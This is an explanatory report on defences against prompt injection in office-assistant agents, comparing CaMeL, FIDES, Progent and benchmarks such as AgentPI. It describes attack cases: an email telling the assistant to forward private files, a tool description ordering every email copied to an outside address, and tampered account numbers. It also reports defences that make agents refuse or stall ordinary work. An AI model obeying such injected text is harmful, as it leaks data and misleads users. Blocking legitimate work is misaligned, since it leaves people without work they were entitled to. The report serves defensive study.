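3. When the program needs a fact from the message, a second, "quarantined" model reads the message and returns the fact.
4. The interpreter stores the fact in a variable, with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
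5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the supplier's message also tells the assistant to forward private files. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't add a step to the program. At most, it can return a false value, such as 90 days instead of 30.

The policies in step 5 limit the damage from false values. For example, if a program takes a recipient's address from the message, a policy can block it from sending anything private to that address. But no policy would stop the false notice period, because the employee asked for whatever the message contained. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) says that CaMeL's designers explicitly don't try to prevent misleading text.

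Narisetty and colleagues also summarise CaMeL's published results. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens. Its designers also found ways to leak information indirectly, for instance by making a secret determine whether the program fails.

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, uses the integrity labels described earlier and lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, the software compares its label with the label on the planner's context. If the result is no less trusted and no more confidential than the context, the planner can read it. Otherwise the software stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name, which the planner can pass to another tool without reading the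 contents.

The FIDES planner can also open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts what it can do afterwards. This option is the main difference between FIDES and CaMeL, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), because a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. If the employee asks the assistant to work through a supplier's checklist, CaMeL has to write its program before reading the checklist. FIDES can read it first, but may then be unable to send an email.

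In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), so developers can use FIDES without implementing it from a research paper.

Copying only part of such a design may not help. Nguyen and colleagues built a simplified check based on CaMeL, without its interpreter or quarantined model. The check derived rules from the user's task and used them to allow or block each command. Across five models, the attack success rate changed by between −3.5 and +4.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. We can infer little about the full CaMeL from this result, but a company that adds a similar check to a command-line agent shouldn't expect the protection reported for CaMeL.

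### What if a trusted input is malicious?

CaMeL's planner needs a description of the available tools and how to call them before it can write a program. Suppose an outside server's tool description includes an instruction, presented as company policy, to copy every email to a certain address. The planner might write that address into the program, and the interpreter would then treat it as part of the trusted plan. A policy that checks only where values came from would let the email through, but one with a fixed list of permitted recipients would stop it.

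*ToolFence* (2026) describes a defence that uses the user's request and trusted tool definitions to decide what a tool may do, so somebody still has to check those definitions. FIDES has the same weakness, because it also trusts tool descriptions. Both weaknesses are deductions from the designs, and an experiment would still have to show how often a planner obeys a malicious description.

A company could write its own descriptions for outside tools, or approve a fixed copy and reject later changes. Labelling all descriptions as untrusted would be simpler, but then the planner couldn't read how its tools work.

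Wrong labels can defeat these designs even when the software works correctly. The proof by Garby and colleagues covers only data labelled untrusted, so it gives no protection against an outsider's text labelled trusted. If the company labels its whole shared index as trusted because staff wrote most of it, a customer's support ticket in that index goes straight into the planner's context, and any action it causes will appear to come from a trusted source.

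Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. They consider labelling the part of these systems most likely to fail in practice, because someone has to decide whether to trust every message header, passage and connected agent. Dongol's fence, which withdraws tools after the agent reads untrusted data, depends on the same decisions. In his model, reading trusted data can even give the agent extra tools.

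Labelling a trustworthy source as untrusted is less dangerous, but it can still disrupt work. If the company does this to its own contract templates, the assistant may refuse to send a contract or keep asking the employee for approval.

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers a group of agents that each run CaMeL separately. If an assistant agent copies outside text into a request to a research agent, the research agent treats that text as trusted and plans from it.

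The paper's solution, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so outside text can travel only in the variables, with its tags attached. Both agents must use Multi-CaMeL for this to work.

The next table applies these designs to six ways a payload could reach the office assistant. The entries follow from how the defences work and are not test results.

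| Where the payload arrives | Delimiters or CounterSteer on tool outputs | CaMeL or FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| An email the assistant opens | Covered | Covered if the label is right |
| An outside tool's description | Not covered | Trusted, and the planner reads it |
| Text the employee pastes into a request | Not covered | Trusted as part of the request |
| A conversation summary added as a user message | Not covered | Covered only if the summary keeps the labels |
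| A saved note loaded into the system prompt | Not covered | Covered only if the note keeps its label |
| The research agent's answer | Covered if it arrives as a tool output | Covered if the label is right |

### Defences that discard what the task needs

A defence can also get a low attack rate by making the agent ignore outside text that it should use. INFUSE's explicit instructions tell the model to disregard any instructions in files. If the employee asks the assistant to follow the setup steps in a README, a model that obeys the defence will fail the task.

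In February 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced AgentPI, a benchmark for context-dependent tasks, which they found missing from earlier tests. It has five types of task, each with an attack that exploits the agent's reason for reading outside text.

| What the user wants | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| The agent calls a particular tool | Gets it to call a different one |
| The agent takes a detail from a tool's output and uses it in the next call | Changes the detail, such as an account number |
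| The agent chooses between two actions according to what it finds | Plants a false fact so that it chooses wrongly |
| The agent works something out, such as the lowest price | Interferes with the calculation |
| The agent follows the instructions in a certain file | Adds a harmful instruction to the file |

Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences and judged that 34 can't handle such tasks on their own. At least five of those 34 can if a person helps, for instance by approving a data transfer. They put CaMeL among the 34 and FIDES among the other seven, which fits the difference in how the two systems plan.

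They then tested eight defences with GPT-4o mini. Two that control the agent's tool calls, Progent and Melon, reduced attacks that switched tools or exploited delegated authority to nearly zero. Both did much worse against changed details, false facts and corrupted calculations, and many of these attacks still worked. The paper reports no significant improvement over an undefended agent for these attacks, but elsewhere gives success rates below 50%, compared with more than 70% without a defence.

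Progent and Melon do better on the first group because they can detect a call that doesn't belong to the task. When an attacker changes an account number, the assistant makes the call the employee wanted, but with one wrong value. A defence would need to have the correct account number to catch that.

With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of AgentPI's tasks when there was no attack. It took about 21% less time than the undefended agent, but Wang and colleagues attribute the speedup to Progent blocking work early rather than to efficiency. With Task Shield, which uses another model to check each action against the user's goal, the agent took three times as long as it did undefended.

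Wang and colleagues classed Progent, Melon and Task Shield among the seven defences that can handle context-dependent tasks. Progent's results suggest that a defence can be designed to handle such tasks and still block most of them. However, GPT-4o mini is an old and fairly weak model, and a stronger one might write better rules for Progent or recover when Progent blocks a call.

Other tests of Progent support the same conclusion. Narisetty and colleagues ran it three times on part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. On the office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a defence, completion still fell from 56.3% to 28.5% with Progent.

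Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent for INFUSE's command-line agent. The adapted version reduced task completion by about two thirds or more on three of four models, and it didn't measurably reduce attack success on any of the five models tested. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The adaptation may be partly responsible, because the original Progent checks structured tool calls, while a single shell command can combine many actions.

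To avoid mistaking inaction for security, Russinovich's tests of CounterSteer compare how often the model takes no action with and without the defence, on tasks that contain no attack. If the undefended model sometimes takes no action and the defended version does so more often, the defended version fails the test, however few attacks succeed. This detects an agent that stops working, but it can miss one that acts and still leaves out something it should have read. A test therefore also needs tasks whose correct answer depends on outside text.

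Some useful tasks may have no good defence yet. In an example from Narisetty and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read an email and add a meeting to the calendar if the email requests one. The sender is supposed to affect what the agent does. CaMeL and some similar systems ask the user to approve the action, but an employee who approves 50 requests a day probably won't read each one carefully.
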